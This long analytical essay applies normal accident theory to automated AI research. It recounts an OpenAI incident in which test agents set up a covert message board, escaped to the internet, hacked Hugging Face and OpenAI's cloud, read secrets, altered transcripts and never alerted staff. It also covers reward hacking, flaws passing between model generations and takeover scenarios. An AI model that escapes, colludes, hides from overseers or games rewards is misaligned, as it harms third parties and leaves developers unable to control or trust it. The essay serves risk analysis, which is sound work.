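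Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and METR discloses that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks, which Anthropic says could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is best treated as a well-informed judgement.

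If the estimate is right, the researchers' own work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power grows no faster than before, better methods must contribute three units instead of one.

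Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If we simply assume that the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine times as much, then settles on about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which seems to agree. But METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of the company's staff was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

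Full automation is still some way off. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August.

AI has been autonomous on some narrower projects. Anthropic asked a group of agents to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 percent using about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

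The remaining gap to full automation may shrink quickly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Anthropic's research is close to full automation by the end of 2027. The extrapolation extends a short trend a long way, so it shows that this outcome is possible but is a poor guide to when it would happen.

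Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic" acceleration of research by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, agreeing with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low but finding it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Signs of complexity

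Perrow's chart already put research firms on the complex side. Automation seems to make them more complex.

One of Perrow's signs of complexity is a component that serves many others. AI developers run huge numbers of experiments on the same code and the same clusters of chips. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of an obscure debugging setting, which had been harmless until then. This is the kind of interaction he had in mind. But AI can make a complex system easier to understand as well as harder. Claude found the cause of the crashes in about two hours, when a person would have needed two or three days.

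The model is the most widely shared component. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, reviews proposed changes to it and judges whether coding sessions have succeeded. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, an auditor based on Opus 5.5 looked for cheating in every model's work, including Opus 5.5's. The researchers checked what the auditor flagged by hand, but this gives little protection against cheating the auditor missed.

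Two checks are worth much less when they fail in the same way. Suppose a program's author and its reviewer each overlook one fault in ten. One fault in a hundred gets past both if their blind spots are unrelated, but one in ten does if their blind spots are identical, because the reviewer then misses everything the author missed. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Anthropic calculated that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers wrote that code, and Claude may well catch a smaller share of the bugs in code it wrote itself.

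Pipelines also contain feedback loops. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the developer rewards a model for good results, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A badly designed task can therefore change how the model behaves elsewhere. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that during one OpenAI training run, agents learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program got hold of the original, copied the answer and received a reward.

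A test score is an indirect instrument, like the valve light at Three Mile Island, because it does not show how the model got the score. In Epoch AI's test, both models reran almost identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. If scores vary by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will typically be about one and a half points too high, even if the method does nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

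People find it harder to follow the work as AI does more of it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

AI research is a complex system by Perrow's definition, which concerns what people can see and understand while the system is running. Using one model as author, reviewer and judge makes it more complex. Software is in some ways much easier to inspect than a reactor, because computers can log every step and researchers can repeat an experiment on a small model to see what went wrong. Epoch AI's staff discovered the inflated results by checking the models' work. But such checks usually come after the work is done.

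### Signs of coupling

The case for tight coupling is weaker. A training run stops when someone turns it off, whereas nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model, and can go back to one if something goes wrong. They can test an idea on a small model in isolation before using it on a large one. They can change the order of the work or drop a method and try another. By Perrow's criteria, these are all typical of loosely coupled systems.

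Most of the slack, though, comes from people having time to see what is happening, and they have less and less of it. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. This slows work, but it also provides a buffer, because a bad change has to wait until someone has read it. If an engineer merges eight times as much code, an hour of careful review becomes a full working day. The company then has to slow down, review less carefully or use an AI reviewer, and Anthropic has already added one.

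Faster research also lets a problem do more damage before anyone notices it. If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up is right, a problem that begins on Friday evening and goes unnoticed until Monday can spread through the equivalent of more than three weeks of work at the old pace.

Restoring a checkpoint helps only if the developer knows when the fault appeared. If a fault appears in May and staff discover it in July, going back may mean losing two months of work, so they will be tempted to patch the fault instead. Models also help write the code, produce the training data and grade the answers for their successors, so a flaw can pass from one model to the next and possibly get worse. Restoring a checkpoint also cannot undo what has already happened outside the company, such as a theft of data.

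Stopping is always possible, but it may have serious drawbacks. The captain of the *Torrey Canyon* could have waited five days for the next suitable tide. An AI company that waits may lose its lead to a competitor, and this pressure can make a system behave as if it were tightly coupled even when nothing physical forces anyone to hurry. But companies do sometimes stop. OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed a release in August 2026, after a serious accident.

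Current pipelines are therefore fairly loosely coupled, but they are becoming more tightly coupled. Full automation would remove the slack that human decisions now provide, unless designers put some back, for example by requiring a delay before each new training run.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off so that the tests would measure their full ability. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI describes the break-in as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to pass the tests.

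The trouble had begun about ten weeks earlier. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from an OpenAI talk, and Sabin adds details from the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **May 8** | An agent with an impossible task finds that it can leave files in a software library that many agents share. |
| **Mid-May** | Another agent lacks a file it needs and leaves a note there asking for it. Others begin to read and write notes. |
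| **Late May** | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| **June 11** | OpenAI starts training another model, whose agents can read the earlier notes. |
| **June 27** | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to the message board and let the test continue. |
| **July 4** | The agents' activity overloads the library and puts it out of service. OpenAI deletes the notes and repairs a flaw. |
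| **Later in July** | Agents get out through a different flaw and break into Hugging Face. |
| **July 19** | Agents begin a break-in that gives them administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. |

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and no agent alerted the staff.

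OpenAI was slow to realise what had happened. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, because someone had used them in an attack. OpenAI discovered only then that its own agents were the attackers.

Understanding the incident took more work. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated it for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Basu reports that they had six days and far more records than they could read, so they relied on AI agents that sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes. The agents under investigation had also altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the team examined.

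This can reasonably be called a normal accident. An impossible task, a missing file and a library that accepted notes would each have been a minor nuisance alone, but together they connected thousands of tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and later linked one training run to the next. Training had rewarded some agents for getting around obstacles, and the safeguards were off for a sensible reason. The combined effect would have been hard to predict, and the damage spread well beyond the part of the system where it started.

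But Perrow excluded accidents in which people had made large, avoidable mistakes, and OpenAI had plenty of warning. Its staff saw the message board in late May and again a month later, and decided to carry on. Chernobyl, which Perrow excluded, also began as a safety test with some protective systems switched off. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged this activity as unsafe. If so, an ordinary safeguard could have prevented the worst of it.

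Perrow might answer that warnings stand out only afterwards, as he said of those before Three Mile Island. The staff who investigated the June alarm found the message board but didn't see what it could lead to, much as the Three Mile Island operators saw a rising water level and misunderstood it. OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have led it to act sooner.

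The two cases differ mainly in how much time people had to act. The operators at Three Mile Island had minutes, while OpenAI had weeks in which it could have stopped the tests without losing much. The OpenAI incident began as a normal accident does, with an interaction that nobody expected, and became serious through an ordinary lapse. It supports Perrow's view of complexity, but it is poor evidence that the system was too tightly coupled for people to intervene in time.

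People had the chance to stop the incident and didn't. A fully automated pipeline is in one respect more worrying, because the alarm might go to another AI system instead. It is discouraging that 1,200 agents failed to report the problem, but they were taking a test and OpenAI had not assigned them to watch for trouble, so a separate AI monitor might do better. The accident was not unique. Sabin notes that within weeks Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

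### Does the theory fit a system that redesigns itself?

Scholars applied normal accident theory to AI well before these events. Matthijs Maas argued in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018) that even narrow AI applications often belong to opaque, tightly coupled networks, where an error can spread before anyone detects it. Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy argued in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023) that AI systems were already highly complex and would become more tightly coupled as they interacted with one another, so a normal accident would happen sooner or later.

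They were mainly concerned with AI systems in use, which are closer to Perrow's examples than a research pipeline is. A nuclear plant keeps roughly the same design for decades, and its operators gradually learn its quirks. A research pipeline exists to produce new models, which then become part of the pipeline, so lessons about one version may not apply to the next. For example, newer models came out after Epoch AI built its test but before it finished the write-up, and they behaved differently.

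Constant change also weakens the evidence from a good safety record. Twenty thousand reactor-years of operation provide a lot of evidence about reactors because most reactors are similar. If a pipeline runs for a year without a serious accident but its main model is replaced every two months, the current version has run for at most two months.

AI agents also differ from valves and pumps in that they search for solutions. In Perrow's argument, failures combine by chance. Agents that are trying to pass a test may look for harmful combinations, since those sometimes let them pass. Suppose one attempt in a million gets around a safeguard. An agent that makes a hundred attempts will almost certainly not get around it. If a thousand agents make a thousand different attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent, and if they share a message board, the others can copy it.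 Perrow's theory probably underestimates the danger from such a system, because the theory doesn't account for components that seek out weaknesses.

A system that redesigns itself can also become safer. Perrow tolerated aviation because airlines and manufacturers learn from crashes. An AI developer can learn faster because it can replay a failure thousands of times without hurting anyone, and automated researchers could simplify tangled code or separate systems that share too much. But this can be hard in practice, as the Hugging Face incident shows. OpenAI repaired one flaw at the start of July, and its agents got out through another before the end of the month.

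Perrow could expect nuclear power to stay in the complex, tightly coupled corner of his chart, but an AI research pipeline's position can change when the developer introduces a new model or a manager drops a review step. His first premise, that the technology is complex and tightly coupled, is only partly true of the pipelines of 2026, which are complex but still leave people time to intervene. The premise would fit a fully automated pipeline much better if the developer removed human decisions and didn't replace them with other delays.

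## How much harm automated AI research could do

Perrow's second premise is that some of a technology's accidents would be catastrophic. No accident in AI research has come close to that, so the case depends on arguments about what could happen as AI takes over more of the work. Flaws in a model's alignment could pass to its successors and grow. AI's capabilities could grow faster than people can make it safe. Or one company or government could get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists versions of all three among the possible reasons for restricting self-improving AI.

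### Flaws passed from model to model

Suppose a model has learned to cheat when a task is impossible, and its developer's tests miss this. The model then writes training exercises for its successor and grades the answers. It rewards some clever cheating, so the successor learns to cheat too. The successor is more capable, so it is also better at cheating undetected. After several rounds, people trust a model with an important task, and it cheats on that task.

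Anthropic says today's models are rarely misaligned, but that the problem could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, "until we lose control of them". It reports no measured case of a flaw growing this way. The closest real event may be the message board at OpenAI, which carried agents' notes from one training run to the next. OpenAI could find and delete those notes, but a flaw inside a model is much harder to locate.

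Small chances add up over many generations of models. Suppose each new model has a 2 percent chance of acquiring a lasting flaw that nobody detects. The chance of at least one such flaw in 30 generations is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. If a generation takes a year, that risk builds up over three decades, and people have time to invent better tests. If a generation takes a month, it builds up in two and a half years, and the risk in the first year is about 22 percent instead of 2 percent.

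The 2 percent is made up, and the result also assumes that the generations are independent. Suppose instead that the developer uses the same method every time, and that the method has a 2 percent chance of always producing flaws and a 98 percent chance of never producing them. Each model still has a 2 percent chance of being flawed, but the chance that at least one of 30 generations is flawed is now also only 2 percent.

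The calculation also assumes that flaws never disappear. If a flawed model has a 10 percent chance of producing a clean successor, perhaps because new training data happen to remove the flaw, the chance that the thirtieth model is flawed falls to about 16 percent.

A flaw that lasts across generations may stay too small to cause a catastrophe. If a model misbehaves once in a million actions and the rate rises by half with each generation, the model 30 generations later will misbehave about once in five actions. If the rate halves each time, the problem practically disappears. People should notice a flaw growing that much well before the 30th generation, so the dangerous flaws are those that grow while the models behave well in tests. Ord mentions a worse possibility, in which a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupts all its successors. Nobody could then count on the flaw being fixed by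 chance, because the system doing the research would be working to prevent that.

### Capabilities that outgrow safeguards

Even if no flaw passed from one model to the next, AI might speed up some kinds of work more than others. A computer can score a faster training method, but it is much harder to score whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. Companies and legislatures also still deliberate at human speed.

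If safety work on a new model takes six months and a new model arrives once a year, the safety team keeps up. If a new model arrives every two months, the team can finish work on only two of the six models that arrive that year. The company then has to wait or use models it does not understand well. Larger jumps between models make this worse. Ord points out that society can learn from the harm that moderately powerful models do, but loses this opportunity if much more powerful ones come next.

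AI may also speed up safety research. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope self-improving AI will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear that alignment will not keep pace. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, sees a contradiction in handing alignment research over to AI completely, because people would still have to align the AI that took over and would have no later chance to correct a mistake.

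### When self-improvement runs away

How far capabilities could outrun safeguards depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Suppose each round of self-improvement produces r times as much gain as the round before. The total gain is then the first gain multiplied by 1 + r + r² + r³ + … If r is below 1, this sum never exceeds 1/(1 − r), which is about 3.3 when r is 0.7 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

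Unlimited growth can still be slow. If each round of improvement gains exactly as much as the last (r = 1) and takes a year, AI improves by the same amount every year. r may also change. If it is 1.2 for the first ten rounds and 0.7 after that, the total levels off at about 38 times the first gain, a limit that may not be reassuring.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a "reproduction number", like the one in epidemiology, to compare the boost that better AI gives to later research with the rate at which research gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. A number above 1 does not imply unlimited growth, because the best ideas within a given approach run out and the number can fall below 1 again.

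In Burtsev's model, a runaway process may be hard to recognise. More staff or chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress doesn't prove that a runaway has begun. A runaway in its early stages may also look like ordinary progress. Several labs can cross the threshold together even if none would alone. Suppose a gain at one lab leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large there and another 0.4 times as large at a rival that copies it. If the rival's gains have the same effects, the reproduction number for the pair is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

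Feedback can speed up AI progress a great deal even below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, AI without feedback takes 72 years to get from human level to superintelligence. Weak feedback that never reaches the threshold cuts this to 53 years, and very strong feedback cuts it to less than six months. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the model, so the results are not forecasts.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, says that self-improvement could in principle make growth faster than exponential, but could also fizzle out fairly quickly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, is AI more capable than large organisations of people.) One reason it might fizzle out is that improving AI reliably requires a good way to measure improvement, and nobody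 yet knows how to test general intelligence far above the human level.

### How close AI research is to the threshold

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates how much gains in AI capability must raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more effort seems to produce about 1 percent more efficiency, which adds about 0.065 points to the index. For progress to accelerate, those 0.065 points must raise research productivity by at least 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point.

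The actual productivity gain per index point seems to have been lower than 15 percent. The index rose 16 points between an early 2025 Claude model and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. That is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent, staff would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

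They also think the return is rising, so a two-year average may understate it. Anthropic's staff have since reported a twelvefold speed-up, but it came with models that also score higher on the index, so it does not show that the company has crossed the threshold.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a runaway requires AI to become able to do more kinds of research tasks and also to do more research with the same computing power. Neither improvement can make up for the lack of the other. Even a very large group of first-year students might never match one outstanding researcher, and a brilliant AI that needs every available chip can do only one thing at a time.

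Each condition holds if its rate of return is above 1. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52). A runaway occurred in 49 percent of simulations that drew the inputs from their plausible ranges. That figure may well be too high, because the model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

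These estimates suggest that a runaway is a serious possibility, but they are too imprecise to show which side of the threshold AI research is on. The recent speed of progress does not show this either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress for a while without causing a runaway.

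### What could hold it back

Sceptics expect shortages of other things, most obviously computing power, to slow AI research once AI can do much more of the thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10 percent to final training runs. A thousand more automated researchers would have to share the chips for experiments, and would also need chips to run on. Some improved methods help only in larger training runs, which take still more computing power.

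A developer cannot run every experiment at once, because many depend on the results of earlier ones, and researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. New methods also take time to reach a finished AI model. In Burtsev's model, if that takes six months and the reproduction number is 2, a gain can at most double every six months, however many researchers there are.

Ord notes that AI might improve the software around a model in seconds, but that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He expects the quick improvements to run out soon if nothing else changes. He also shows that an infinite "singularity" would require the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely.

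Individual improvements also have limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can become at most twice as fast on that chip. METR (2026) adds that agents may do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

Genewein and colleagues think that adding more inexpensive researchers could overcome some of these limits. Keeping chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Human researchers take years to train, but a company could increase the number of copies of an AI researcher it runs 20-fold within hours by taking chips from other work.

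The sceptics have a strong case that growth won't be infinite, but a weaker one that it won't be dangerous. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without runaway growth, each year would bring a decade of progress, which Ord thinks would introduce many of the same dangers. Physical limits also slow some effects of AI more than others. Anthropic points out that intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, but a model can break into computers without needing anyone to build a factory first.

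### One developer far ahead

Faster research widens the gap between the leader and everyone else. If research runs ten times as fast, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. The leader could use its advantage to hack or outcompete its rivals, and then stop them from catching up. Cunningham and colleagues imagine Anthropic or the US government becoming far more capable than anyone else, and warn that political elites could use a temporary surge of power to capture institutions. Anthropic mentions surveillance of whole populations and manipulation tailored to each person.

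A lead in AI research may not last, since rivals hire each other's staff and copy each other's ideas. But if it does last, the result could be terrible even if the AI works as intended, and a perfectly obedient AI might suit a would-be dictator best. Perrow rates technologies by their accidents, so his scheme does not cover this danger. The danger still makes accidents more likely, because developers who fear falling behind have a reason to take risks.

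Conitzer analyses the race as a game between two developers. Going ahead with self-improving AI is worth 1 to the developer that does so and causes expected damage of r to each developer. If r is 0.75, each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. But if both go ahead, each suffers expected damage of 1.5 for a benefit of 1, so both would have been better off stopping. If r is 1.5, neither has any reason to go ahead.

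That changes if the danger is all or nothing, so that a second project adds no further risk. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead then faces damage of 1.5 whatever it does, so it does better by going ahead too and taking the benefit of 1. Conitzer compares the two developers to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable, who both light candles because each expects the other to. Both would be safer if they agreed to stop. The game also leaves out everyone else, who would share the damage but have no part in the decision.

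### Amodei's forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the potential damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

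Amodei is an interested party, because his company sells AI models and a warning about how powerful they will soon be also advertises them. Limits on the pace of development might also benefit a company that is already ahead. But such limits would slow his own company too, and Conitzer doubts that any company would market its products by how much damage they can do. OpenAI, which has similar interests, also treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic".

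Amodei forecast what a swarm could do and did not say that it probably would. The forecast also goes far beyond anything that has happened. The attack on Hugging Face reached a few dozen servers. An attack on the whole internet would have to take over millions of machines and hold them while defenders, who also have AI, tried to take them back.

### Comparison with nuclear accidents

The disaster Amodei describes would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is roughly comparable to Fukushima. Japan's government estimates the cost of that accident at more than 20 trillion yen, or about $130 billion to $200 billion depending on the exchange rate. Other AI disasters could be much worse.

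| | Size | Reversibility | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reactor accident** | Up to tens of thousands of deaths, and the loss of whole towns | Slow, over decades | Mainly bystanders and future generations |
| **Accidental nuclear war** | Millions of deaths or more | Partial at best | Much of the world |
| **AI attack on computer networks** | Perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, with an unknown number of deaths | Mostly reversible, except for stolen secrets | Anyone who depends on computers |
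| **Permanent loss of control over AI** | Possibly everyone | None | Everyone, including future generations |

A reactor accident happens in one place, and its harm mostly diminishes with distance. Contaminated land slowly recovers. Half the radioactive caesium, for example, decays every 30 years. AI software can copy itself to other computers, so distance offers no protection, and the problem may grow until someone stops it. But people can restore a computer from a backup in an afternoon, far faster than they can restore a contaminated town. An AI attack is likely to be easier to reverse than a reactor accident as long as people remain in control, and much harder if they do not.

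In Perrow's terms, an AI company's researchers are the operators, its customers are second-party victims, and nearly everyone else is a bystander. The researchers are well paid and can resign, while most of the people at risk have no say in how the company trains its models. By Perrow's standards this is as bad as nuclear power or worse, because even people who never use AI and live on the other side of the world from any data centre would be at risk.

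### Can Perrow's chart hold an unprecedented catastrophe?

In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with self-improving AI. The suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws in software to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants were imagining very different outcomes if self-improvement really took off, and he sorted these into three levels:

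1. AI is a much stronger version of what exists now, and it acts mainly through computers.
2. AI also acts directly in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, but people can still follow its reasoning.
3. AI understands the world in ways that people cannot grasp, much as a dog cannot grasp its owner's decision to move to Japan.

Conitzer does not know how anyone could show which level to expect.

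Perrow placed nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA on his chart even though nobody had seen an accidental nuclear war or a catastrophe caused by recombinant DNA. But physicists knew what a warhead could do, and biologists knew how epidemics spread. We have similar knowledge about the first level, because people have plenty of experience with cyberattacks. We have much less about the second and almost none about the third.

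Automated AI research belongs on Perrow's chart as a long bar instead of a point, because the harm it could do varies so widely. The low end is a large cyberattack, which might kill hundreds of people if it shut down enough hospitals. That is about as many as Perrow expected to die in the worst accidents at the chemical plants he tolerated. The high end lies beyond nuclear weapons on the chart. Harm at the low end could justify restricting the research, but the case for abandoning it depends mostly on the high end.

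The threshold formula depends heavily on how much harm automated AI research could do. Suppose a loss of control would kill all eight billion people, and that doing without the research would lead to a million deaths a year. Giving it up then saves lives on average if the yearly chance of losing control is greater than one in 8,000. This threshold is so low that anyone who can describe how a technology might cause extinction could use the same argument to condemn almost any technology, so there has to be evidence for each step that leads to extinction.

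Agents have escaped from tests and attacked real systems, AI is speeding up AI research, and the best estimates do not rule out runaway acceleration. There is much less evidence that flaws would grow over many generations of models, or that an AI could keep control of the physical world while people tried to stop it. Someone could accept all this evidence and still put the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred or one in a million. Under the formula, the first estimate means giving up automated AI research and the second means keeping it.

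## Whether the danger can be engineered away

Perrow's third premise is that no amount of redesign, training or better management would remove the danger. Researchers have debated this premise since the 1980s, mostly as it applies to older technologies.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations do dangerous work at high speed and have very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, name three: a Californian electricity grid, American air traffic control and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The carriers are the most surprising. One officer compared the job to running San Francisco Airport with a staff of 20-year-olds and a single short runway that rocks from side to side. About half the officers leave each year, and almost the entire crew changes about every 40 months.

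Rochlin and colleagues think the Navy benefits from this constant turnover. Nearly everyone on board is both learning a job and teaching one, and newcomers question old habits before the crew can grow complacent. Long-serving petty officers carry knowledge from ship to ship. The written rules largely record past errors, so they forbid actions that have ended badly but don't cover how to run the ship well. Crews learn that through months of practice at sea. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment visibly increased.

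The carriers also seem to combine central command with local discretion, which Perrow doubted any organisation could do. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations if he sees danger. He doesn't need permission, and nobody punishes him if he is wrong.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this less impressive than it looks. The sailor can only decide to stop, and stopping is almost always safe because there is little other traffic around a carrier. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. Local discretion works best when anyone can make a safe choice without knowing what is happening elsewhere.

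AI researchers usually have such a choice, because stopping a training run or a test endangers nobody. A company could give every engineer the same duty to stop the work that the sailor has.

In other respects an AI company is not much like a carrier. The organisations in these studies understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. Air traffic control had stayed much the same for 30 years. A peacetime navy can also cancel flights in bad weather without losing much. AI developers only partly understand their models, replace them every few months and compete with one another. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the subject, adds that the units in the original research were parts of larger organisations and may not have been typical of them. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that the practices they saw had produced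 those records.

### Near-misses and backups

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons and sided with Perrow. He found a long series of near-misses in organisations that had every reason to be careful. The warning system's false alarms are well-known examples. *Machine Failing*, an article on accidents with military software, describes one from 1979, in which data from a training tape and a momentary circuit failure together produced a report of a major Soviet attack.

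Leveson and colleagues object that near-misses may show either how lucky everyone was or how well the defences worked. It would help to know how many safeguards were left when each incident ended, since a near-miss is reassuring if the error got past only one safeguard out of five, but not if it got past four.

Perrow's other main argument is that adding safeguards also adds complexity. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup for the rubber ring that sealed each joint of its booster rockets. Both rings failed in the cold. The backup had convinced managers that launching was safe, so it made the accident more likely.

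Leveson and colleagues accept all this, but reply that backups are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can often remove a hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material or fitting a door that cuts the power when someone opens it. They can also separate parts that don't need to be connected. Many of these changes make a system simpler.

This reply weakens Perrow's premise considerably. He showed that one common remedy can backfire, and then wrote as if there were few others.

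### Designing safety into the whole system

Perrow gave each industry one place on his chart of complexity and coupling, but engineers have some choice about both. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened its coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly by how often they had accidents, which would make his theory circular.

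Leveson's approach starts by defining what must never happen in the system as a whole. NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows why reliable parts are not enough. Its legs normally sent a brief false signal as they unfolded. The software was written to treat such a signal as a landing, so it shut off the engines and the spacecraft crashed. Every part worked as specified, so a second copy of each would not have helped. The designers needed a rule that the engines must never stop above the ground, and a way to enforce it.

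An AI developer could write similar rules. For example, an agent in a test must have no route to the internet, and agents in one training run must not be able to leave messages for agents in the next. Either rule, properly enforced, would have prevented much of what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, without anyone having to predict the exact series of events.

Such rules are easiest to add early. *Machine Failing* cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions are made at the concept stage. When Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's plans to return to the Moon, pushing for speed shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because engineers had to redo so much work, and it made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety saved time and money. Unlike the owners of a finished reactor, AI companies still have a chance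 to add these rules early, because they are still deciding how their automated pipelines will work.

A safety rule works only if someone can state it and check it. The US Navy's programme to stop submarines from flooding had gone 45 years without losing a submarine to hull failure when Leveson and colleagues wrote. But flooding is easy to define, nobody on board benefits from it, and the Navy has no competitors that might put it out of business. AI developers can state and check the rule that a model must have no route to the internet, but nobody yet has a reliable way to check that the model's aims match what its developers intend.

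### Learning from small errors

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why the United States had so far avoided a civilian technological catastrophe. They found that regulators protected against the worst outcomes, leaned towards caution, tested for hazards, set priorities and learned from mistakes, though they had expected to find that regulators had done badly and been lucky. For example, farmers sprayed fruit with arsenic for decades, and complaints about residues gradually led to legal limits, better washing and calls from farmers' organisations for less toxic insecticides.

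Trial and error works well only if mistakes do bearable harm and people discover them quickly. Morone and Woodhouse's main idea is that regulators can often create these conditions. The best example is recombinant DNA, which Perrow wanted to restrict. In the 1970s regulators banned the riskiest experiments, graded the others by danger and required laboratories to contain them. Scientists then tested some of the worst cases under controlled conditions. As reassuring results came in, regulators gradually relaxed the rules.

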